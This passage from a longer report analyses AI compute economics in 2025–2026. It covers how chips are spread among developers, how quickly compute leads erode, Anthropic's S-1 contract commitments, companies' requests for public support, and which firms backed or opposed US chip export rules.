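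It is unclear how much this speeds up OpenAI's progress. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but researchers also had more compute that month, so the agents may not have caused the increase, and OpenAI had no comparison group. The evaluator METR (2026) finds the wider evidence similarly hard to interpret. Few tests of AI research ability compare agents with people who had a long time to work on the same problem, and an agent that does well on textbook problems may not be able to improve much on a leading developer's highly optimised methods.

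### Longer answers and more customers

Reasoning models created another use for chips, because a developer can let a model think for longer, or have it try a problem several times and choose the best answer. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). At that price, answering a million questions a day would cost $300,000 a day.

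The number of chips a company has is only a rough guide to how much AI work it can do. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak number of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. A Google TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3. But running AI agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips can exchange data. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes those factors and estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

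Chip shortages have delayed products and held back sales, although the known effects are often small. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was out of GPUs and could not release GPT-4.5 to all its paying customers at once. Subscribers on the $20 plan waited about a week. A month later, OpenAI temporarily limited how many images people could make with its new image generator. In July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions, which was more serious because it turned away people who wanted to pay.

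Microsoft has come closest to giving a number for lost sales. In January 2026 its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Azure, its cloud business, would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters. Part of Azure's shortage was Microsoft's choice, because it had kept some of those GPUs for its own products and research.

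Prices also indicate a shortage. The hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025.

### Who has the chips

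Google owns about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that Google's own TPUs provide about three quarters of that share. Meta owns roughly a tenth of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

These national shares do not show exactly who can use the chips, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China. China's own chip production is unlikely to change the shares much soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

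The five developers in the table build the best models, but together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but installation takes time, so Epoch AI puts the number in operation at between 12 and 16 million. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of that. The compute that the five developers didn't use went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

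| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Arena rating, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1,481 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 1,494 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1,503 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Not listed |
| SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1,495 |

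The compute figures come from Epoch AI and the ratings from Stanford HAI. Among the four developers with ratings, the one with the most compute has the lowest rating, and xAI is rated slightly higher than OpenAI with about a third of OpenAI's chips. This is weak evidence that chips don't matter, because there are only four companies, the gaps in rating are tiny, and people who vote on chat answers may reward a pleasant style. It is stronger evidence that having two or three times a rival's compute does not guarantee a visibly better model.

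Developers are also hard to compare because they divide their chips differently. OpenAI gave research a larger share of its computing power in 2024 than in 2025, when research got about half, but its fleet grew so fast that research still had more to use. The whole fleet was equivalent to 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024, and half of the fleet a year later was more than twice that. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers of its own Gemini models. Its AI laboratory shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems. Meta used about as much compute for recommendations as for frontier AI in mid-2025, according to outside estimates.

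Anthropic's recent growth suggests that commercial success can lead to more chips, as well as result from them. Its 2025 cloud computing bill was reportedly just over 40% of OpenAI's. In the first three months of 2026, its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, and it then bought much more capacity. By the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A chart of revenue against chips would make it look as though having more chips had brought in the customers, even though revenue from customers was paying for many of them.

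Leading developers can still expand by taking over capacity that others use. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, neither could outgrow the industry for long without taking chips from the other, and a rule on who may buy chips would matter much more to both.

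### How quickly the advantage fades

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye, who looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Less than 18 months after o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at 30 cents per question, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents per question. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games.

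The price falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Part of the early fall would then come from companies losing that extra profit rather than from answers needing less computing.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the contribution of better algorithms to falling AI prices. It finds that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It looks separately at open-weight models, which many companies can offer, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins. It then removes the fall in hardware prices, which leaves a gain of about 3-fold a year from algorithms.

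These rates give a rough idea of how long an advantage in compute might last. The table shows how long a developer would have to wait before it could afford the same score as a rival that can spend ten times as much on each answer.

| Yearly fall in cost | What the rate describes | Time for the cost to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | A score that a model has just reached | About 6 months |
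| 13-fold | The average in Roodman and Bye's data | About 11 months |
| 4.7-fold | A score first reached two years earlier | About 18 months |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone | About 25 months |

The table covers the cost of running models, but the rival also has to train one, and estimates of training costs are less certain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the cost of matching an existing ability falls extremely fast, though the discussion below the post also considers rates of 16- to 26-fold a year. Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know the goal is achievable, can read published methods and can train on a better model's answers, which researchers call distillation.

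DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, became the best-known example of catching up. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI showed an early version of its o1 model, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. R1 was based on DeepSeek's V3, whose final training run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* put the cost of training at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips.

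DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was widely misunderstood. DeepSeek's report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments, which account for most of OpenAI's research compute. The figure is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run with a known method, but it is little guide to the cost of finding that method. The episode did show that a company with far fewer chips could get close to the leaders within months. It did not reduce demand for chips, and the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year.

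Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best models since then. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they were about three months behind on average. Stanford HAI found that the gap briefly closed in 2024 but reopened in 2025. In its March 2026 ratings, DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by no more than a year.

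The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this threat to the leading companies is smaller than it appears, because their models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. When a rival matches last year's performance at a tenth of the cost, the leader may already offer it just as cheaply, along with a better model. That seems right, and revenue supports it. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, a much larger gap than the one in their models' ratings. Lower prices in China and a preference for domestic suppliers elsewhere may explain some of the revenue gap.

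For any particular ability, then, a lead bought with chips seems to last between a few months and a year. A company can stay ahead longer, but only if it keeps buying chips. If a developer had 10% of the world's AI compute and bought nothing for a year while the total tripled, its share would fall to 3.3%. An export rule that keeps chips from a competitor for three years could therefore be worth more to a developer than the head start from a single large purchase. AI-assisted research might make leads last longer if the company with the most agents also improves them fastest, but OpenAI's figures are too recent and too hard to interpret to show that.

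### Separating chips from talent and algorithms

Good methods can sometimes replace a lot of computing. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, performed similarly to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI credits this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. But a large model may still be better at tasks those benchmarks don't cover.

It is harder to say how much of a company's success comes from its chips and how much from its people. The 3-fold figure for algorithms comes from comparing prices across the whole market, so it cannot explain why Anthropic did better than Meta. Better algorithms also come partly from experiments, which need chips, and chips help attract the people who design those experiments. When Meta was recruiting top researchers in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg offered them enormous pay and promised that their lab would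 have "industry-leading levels of compute".

A proper test would give similar research teams different numbers of chips and compare their results after a year or two. No company has published one, so a developer that tells a government its lead depends on chips could be right, but it can't cite a measurement that rules out its researchers, data or customers as the main reason.

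## Company accounts, chip contracts and requests for public support

A developer that wants chips for the next few years must commit now to paying for them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracks signed contracts for AI computing power and attributes $730 billion to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. Outsiders knew little about how binding such commitments were until Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on October 26, 2026. This is the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares on an American stock exchange.

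### The largest commitments

The table separates money a buyer owes whatever happens from money it may never spend. The Anthropic rows rely on two readings of the company's prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The other rows come from AIStockWire and company announcements.

| Buyer | Seller | Size | Period | How firm |
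|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | $300 billion | About five years from 2027 | Cancellation terms not public |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Not public | Cancellation terms not public |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | Seven to eight years | Cancellation terms not public |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42 billion | Several years | Partly cancellable |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Firm minimum |
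| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Firm minimum |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Firm minimum, except for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Anthropic | Google and others, for more TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | Depends on delivery, prices and other conditions |
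| Meta | CoreWeave and Nebius | Up to $65 billion | Mostly five to six years | No contract known to be non-cancellable |

A firm minimum requires Anthropic to pay even if it leaves the chips idle. If it spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, subject to some exceptions. It can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach.

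The SpaceX deal is much less binding, despite its size. In May 2026, SpaceX told its investors that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month (quoted in Willison 2026). By October the two companies had expanded the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, payable once SpaceX delivers everything. But Anthropic could leave the deal in 2027 having paid only a fraction of the full $120.5 billion.

Estimates of Anthropic's total compute commitments differ because they count different things. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion when chip leases are included. The November 10 version of the prospectus gives about $900.9 billion, but half of that is an estimate of future payments on leases that hadn't started, some of which Anthropic can terminate. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion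 as non-cancellable, which is probably the best single figure for the commitments Anthropic can't easily get out of.

No comparable figure exists for OpenAI, which has not published a prospectus. Its contract totals come from suppliers' filings and announcements, which do not show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of those contracts. OpenAI may therefore be more tightly bound by its contracts than Anthropic, or far less.

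OpenAI's spending targets are weak evidence of what it has to pay, because a company can revise a target by issuing new slides. In November 2025, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. OpenAI gave investors a figure of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

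Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta mostly build and own their data centres, so most of their exposure is in capital spending. Early in 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, Google $175 billion to $185 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Their boards could still cut these plans, although the companies had already ordered much of the equipment. The companies also rent capacity. Amazon had $165 billion of leases that had not yet started, Sean reports, and Microsoft is a large customer of smaller cloud companies. In a 2025 contract with one of them, Nebius, Microsoft committed to spend $17.4 billion through 2031, with an option to raise the total to $19.4 billion.

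SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026, or 86% of its capital spending, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026). It is counting on customers such as Anthropic to stay, though they can leave at short notice.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several of these sellers also own shares in their customers. In March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares in April and offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes on under their commercial agreements. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, when OpenAI also promised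 to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

Chip makers also finance their customers. Nvidia agreed in February 2026 to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it installs AMD's chips, so AMD pays its customer in stock. Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, has promised to accept interest-bearing notes for up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt each quarter instead of being paid in cash, so $1 billion of rent would become a debt of $1.56 billion after five years.

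Critics call these deals circular because a supplier's money can come back to it as sales. If a cloud provider invests $5 billion in a developer that spends all of it on the provider's chips, the provider can report $5 billion of revenue without any outside customer having paid for anything. This is a good reason to be careful with sales figures, but the arrangement is not unusual. Car makers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars. Such deals become dangerous when too few final customers buy the developer's products, because the supplier then loses both its sales and its investment.

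Nvidia has a stake on both sides of a deal between Reflection AI and SpaceX, as Constantin (2026) points out in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*. Reflection AI, a start-up in which Nvidia has invested, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing through 2029, and SpaceX buys its chips from Nvidia.

These links complicate the earlier prediction that chip sellers and chip buyers will want different policies, but perhaps only slightly. Amazon's agreement normally limits its stake in Anthropic to 12%. With a stake that size, if an export rule cost Amazon $1 billion, it would have to raise Anthropic's value by about $8.3 billion for Amazon to break even.

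Outsiders have trouble tracing the business ties between AI companies and their partners. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found eighteen supply, investment and hosting relationships, but both sides named only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same loan notes differed by $15.7 billion.

### The Federal Trade Commission's staff report

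In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal powers to demand internal documents from all five companies, so its staff saw contracts that no outsider had read.

They found that the cloud providers had received a share of future profits and, depending on the deal, rights to a share of revenue, to be consulted on certain decisions or to be the developer's exclusive or preferred supplier. The developers got money and discounted computing, and had to spend much of the money on their partner's cloud. Some partners also shared technical information, such as how models performed on the provider's chips.

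The staff raised three concerns. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. The partnerships could also make it costly for OpenAI and Anthropic to change providers, because of the contracts and because software tuned for one kind of chip needs work before it runs well on another. And the providers could learn sensitive information about companies they compete with.

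These were possible effects, and the staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The second concern looks weaker now, because OpenAI has since signed large contracts with Oracle and Amazon, and Anthropic with Microsoft. The first concern looks stronger, because when chips are scarce, a provider that has promised $100 billion of capacity to one developer has less to offer start-ups, even if it doesn't want to exclude them.

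### What a fixed bill does to a company's incentives

The minimum Anthropic must pay under its contract with Amazon averages $11 billion a year over ten years. If the computing power, fully used, brought in $20 billion a year from customers, Anthropic would make $9 billion a year before other costs.

If half the customers left, revenue would fall to $10 billion while the bill stayed at $11 billion, and Anthropic would lose $1 billion. If it paid only for what it used, its bill would fall to $5.5 billion and it would still make $4.5 billion. Under the fixed contract, each dollar of lost sales reduces Anthropic's profit by a dollar instead of 45 cents, so a policy that kept those customers would be worth $10 billion a year to it instead of $4.5 billion.

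A developer with large fixed bills therefore has more reason to want government contracts, permission to sell abroad, and rules that don't put customers off. It also has more to lose from a limit on AI development. If a law capped the computing each developer could use for research, Anthropic would still owe Amazon for the chips and would have to find paying customers to use them. This counteracts the selfish reason developers have for wanting a common limit in Gan's model of AI races.

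Delays in getting power or permits hurt both Microsoft and Anthropic. Anthropic can cancel any part of their agreement that Microsoft has not delivered, so if a data centre waits a year for electricity, Microsoft loses the rent and Anthropic loses the sales it would have made. Borrowing costs also affect Anthropic, because other companies borrow to build what it rents and charge it enough to cover the interest.

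Fixing chip prices for years in advance weakens one of a developer's incentives to support an export ban. In the earlier example, a ban helped domestic buyers by making chips cheaper. A developer with fixed prices would gain less than a domestic rival that waited to buy, which would get the full benefit. It is hard to tell how far this applies to Anthropic because it blacked out its price per group of chips in the published contracts.

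Anthropic's contracts give it a strong interest in growth, but they don't make it desperate for help, because it could pay the next year's bills even if sales disappointed. It had $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year after September 2026, and $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its share sale in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

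### The tax credit and the "backstop"

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI wrote to the White House's science and technology office asking, among other requests, for an expansion of the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit. Through this credit, the government refunds part of the cost of building a chip factory (35% from 2026). OpenAI wanted it to also cover AI data centres, makers of AI servers, and parts for the electricity grid such as transformers. It argued that this would make capital cheaper and encourage private investors to invest earlier.

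If a one-gigawatt data centre costs between $35 billion and $50 billion and all of that qualified, the credit would be worth $12 billion to $17.5 billion. OpenAI would have received little of this directly, because companies such as Oracle own the buildings and chips. It reported only $46 million of capital spending in one quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*. But it would have gained if those companies had passed on the savings in lower prices.

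In its letter, OpenAI also asked for faster permits, 100 gigawatts of new power capacity a year, and grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. It based these requests mainly on competition with China and on economic growth. OpenAI said China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51.

On November 5, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking for banks, private investors and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She mentioned a federal "backstop", meaning a promise to cover lenders' losses. Friar withdrew the word that evening and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure. The next day David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out any federal bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would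 take its place. Altman then wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", but acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States.

Critics found the October letter and accused OpenAI of having asked for what it denied wanting. The accusation was only partly fair, because the letter requested guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centres, not a guarantee of OpenAI's debts. But the difference matters less to taxpayers than to OpenAI's reputation, since a tax credit costs the public billions even if everything goes well, while a guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower fails.

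Private companies already provide backstops, which gives some idea of what a federal one would be worth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan package for TPUs that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom promised to cover part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not protect. This 2.75-point gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders also get repaid first. The promise therefore reduces interest on the $24 billion by at most $660 million a year.

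### Power and permits in 2026

In 2026 the companies' public requests were less about money and more about electricity, and most came with an offer. Residents near planned data centres worried about their bills, and some tried to stop construction. AIStockWire reported that eight towns in Ohio voted to ban data centres above 25 megawatts.

Microsoft promised in January to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and not to ask towns for lower property taxes. In February, Anthropic promised to pay for grid upgrades and called for faster permitting, power-line construction and grid connections. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a White House pledge to pay for the new power they need. *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI published further data-centre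 commitments in November, together with policy recommendations.

The most unusual request came from SpaceX, which in January asked the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that licenses satellites, for permission to launch up to a million of them as orbiting data centres. They would run on sunlight and need no grid connection. SpaceX has since made an exclusive hardware agreement with Nvidia for the project, according to *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers* (Leong, 2026).

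### Who would gain from public support

Some of this support has a reasonable public case. A power line or a transformer factory serves homes and other industries as well as data centres. Manufacturers may hesitate to expand for a boom that could end, and a guarantee can persuade them to do so. If American computing capacity helps national security, companies will build less of it than the country needs, because nobody pays them for the security benefit. Faster permits cost the Treasury little, although people living near a site may have less chance to object.

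The main objection is that shareholders would keep the profits while the public shared the losses. Suppose the government guarantees a $10 billion loan to a data-centre company that has a 10% chance of failing with half the debt unpaid. The expected cost to taxpayers is $500 million. If the company succeeds, taxpayers get nothing back, and the shareholders have benefited from years of cheaper borrowing. The company may also take bigger risks because it knows the government would cover the unpaid debt.

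A government could answer part of the objection by charging for its help, as private companies do. Google received rights to buy shares in TeraWulf, a data-centre developer, in return for backing the rent at one of the sites built for Anthropic. The US government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, in exchange for grants it had mostly already promised. OpenAI's October letter asked for a tax credit, which would not give the public a stake.

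Subsidies might not lead to more computing power. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, since investors lent nearly $50 billion for an Anthropic project announced when the company had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue. That is a single case, and lenders might be much less willing to back a start-up without Google or Broadcom behind it. But if memory chips and packaging limit supply, a tax credit for data centres would mostly help buyers bid up the price of the same chips. On this evidence, help with power and permits, the cheapest of the companies' requests, is also the most likely to work, because a shortage of electricity can leave finished chips unused.

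### What companies tell investors

When companies ask governments for support, they tend to talk about China, jobs and growth, but they tell investors more about the bills they have to pay. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it must gain customers and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its commitments. Kahn reports that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had signed up for about $10.8 billion of future services, while Anthropic now owes its three largest cloud suppliers at least $276 billion.

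In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz points to two other passages in the filing. In one, Anthropic says it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. In the other, it treats most measures to slow development as something the whole industry would have to adopt, and does not plan to take them alone. Gan's model predicts that a purely selfish company would take this position, but a company that sincerely feared a race could take it too.

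SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its third-quarter report, similarly warns investors that the company's AI plans depend on obtaining enough power and GPUs, borrowing on acceptable terms, and how governments write and apply regulations.

Securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, so these statements are better evidence of financial need than a speech or a policy paper. But the same law encourages companies to list every risk their lawyers can think of. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's list includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Listing regulation as a risk doesn't show that a company will lobby against it.

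In July 2025, Anthropic argued that the United States needed at least 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2028 to stay ahead of China, and asked for faster permits and grid connections. Its minimum-spending contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon cannot explain that argument, because it signed them later, between November 2025 and April 2026. A more general need for computing power could explain it, because Anthropic was already spending about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025.

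## Which companies backed and opposed each chip export rule

Economic theory predicts that companies selling chips will oppose export limits and developers with no chips to sell will support them. Since January 2025, the United States has introduced, dropped and rewritten its export rules several times, and companies publicly took sides in most of the resulting disputes.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

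The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier controls had focused on China and a small group of other countries, but this rule covered the whole world. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The 18 close American allies in Tier 1 could buy as many chips as they wanted. Tier 3 countries, including China and Russia, could expect the US government to refuse every licence.

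Most other countries were in Tier 2, and each could import the equivalent of 49,901 H100s through 2027, worth about $1.25 billion. A Tier 2 buyer could get up to 1,699 H100 equivalents without a licence, and a company that met strict security standards could accumulate up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. American cloud providers had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

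Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, immediately criticised the rule as "sweeping overreach" that would weaken American competitiveness without improving security (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*). Nvidia was then looking for government customers around the world, including Gulf states that were paying for enormous data centres. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that earlier controls had pushed American chip companies out of China, and that the rule would force them to retreat from the rest of the world and Huawei would take their place.

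Huang had been much milder in December 2024, when the government tightened controls on the machines and software used to make chips. When asked about them, he said dealings with the administration had been "great". Those controls cost Nvidia little and made it harder for Huawei to catch up.

Oracle, a cloud provider, objected in a series of blog posts. CSIS links the objection to Oracle's plans to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, a Tier 2 country. If spending roughly tracks computing power, Oracle would have needed about $93 billion of AI compute worldwide to stay under the 7% limit.

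In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, publicly asked the Trump administration to remove the rule's caps on Tier 2 countries, even though Microsoft stood to gain from the rule. CSIS expected it to push those countries towards the large American cloud providers, because those companies could get approval more easily than local ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis included the words "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" in the title of its report on the rule. Microsoft may have valued its own growth in Tier 2 countries more than protection from their local providers.

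OpenAI took a middle position. In its March 2025 advice to the White House, it proposed keeping the three tiers but letting more countries into the top one, while still shutting out China.

Anthropic supported the rule and wanted parts of it to be stricter, arguing that America's lead in compute was essential to national security and prosperity. According to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025), Anthropic asked that April for a lower cap on purchases without a licence in Tier 2, country tiers that reflected security and the risk of smuggling, and more money for enforcement.

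These requests would have hindered Chinese developers, who compete with Anthropic. Stricter limits on Tier 2 purchases could also have left more chips for American buyers. But adjusting the tiers could have let a country with good security buy more chips, and a developer that only wanted cheaper chips would have had no reason to suggest that.

### "Tall tales"

Anthropic's post also described smugglers hiding chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and said American companies should focus on innovation. "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI," the spokesperson added.

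Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*, reported that remark as an accusation against Anthropic. The full sentence is about America, but Nvidia was replying to Anthropic, so most people would have understood whom Nvidia meant. Anthropic answered that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and stood by its proposals.

Nvidia's charge could equally have applied to Nvidia, which was asking the same regulators to change the same rule in a way that would increase its sales. In December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting Nvidia's profits for years by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). At the same hearing, Huang said he believed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen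 Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens, which was Anthropic's main complaint, though Huang's statement doesn't prove the story about the lobsters.

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it was withdrawing the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies would have had to comply.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China or any other country under an American arms embargo. In late 2025 its supporters tried to add it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

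Nvidia opposed the act, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve anyone else. Microsoft publicly supported it. That November, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff that it also supported the act.

The earlier export ban example helps explain what the two cloud providers had to gain. When the seller kept its price low and rationed chips, a ban gave home buyers 80 chips instead of 53. A law making the seller serve them first would do the same. But if the seller charged as much as the highest bidders would pay, home buyers would already be getting all the chips they wanted at that price, so serving them first would not get them any more.

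A right to buy chips first is valuable only when the seller has more orders than chips. Microsoft faced such a shortage of GPUs, which was holding back Azure's growth. Few advanced chips could legally go to China in the autumn of 2025, so the act would mainly have protected buyers like Microsoft if the government reopened that market.

If Nvidia really never put foreign customers ahead of American ones, the act would have meant little more than paperwork and delay for the company. Its opposition suggests that it expected to lose sales under the act, or feared that Chinese customers would stop relying on a supplier that had to serve them last.

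Congress left the act out. Nvidia had lobbied to remove it with White House support, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

### Sales of the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with the Biden administration's limits on sales to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to personal lobbying by Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials were so angry that they told companies not to buy the H20.

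Nvidia had not always been so open about wanting these sales. When the White House asked for advice on AI policy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World. Nvidia would have profited from sales to China as much in March as in July, so a company's silence may mean only that it expects officials to refuse.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences for the H200 and AMD's similar MI325X. ABC News reports that the rule set conditions on security and supply.

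The payment gave the government its own financial interest in exports. It also weakened Nvidia's incentive to favour Chinese buyers. If Nvidia sold a chip in China for $30,000, it would keep $22,500. With enough American demand, it would earn more by selling that chip at home at the same price, unless the Chinese customer paid at least a third more.

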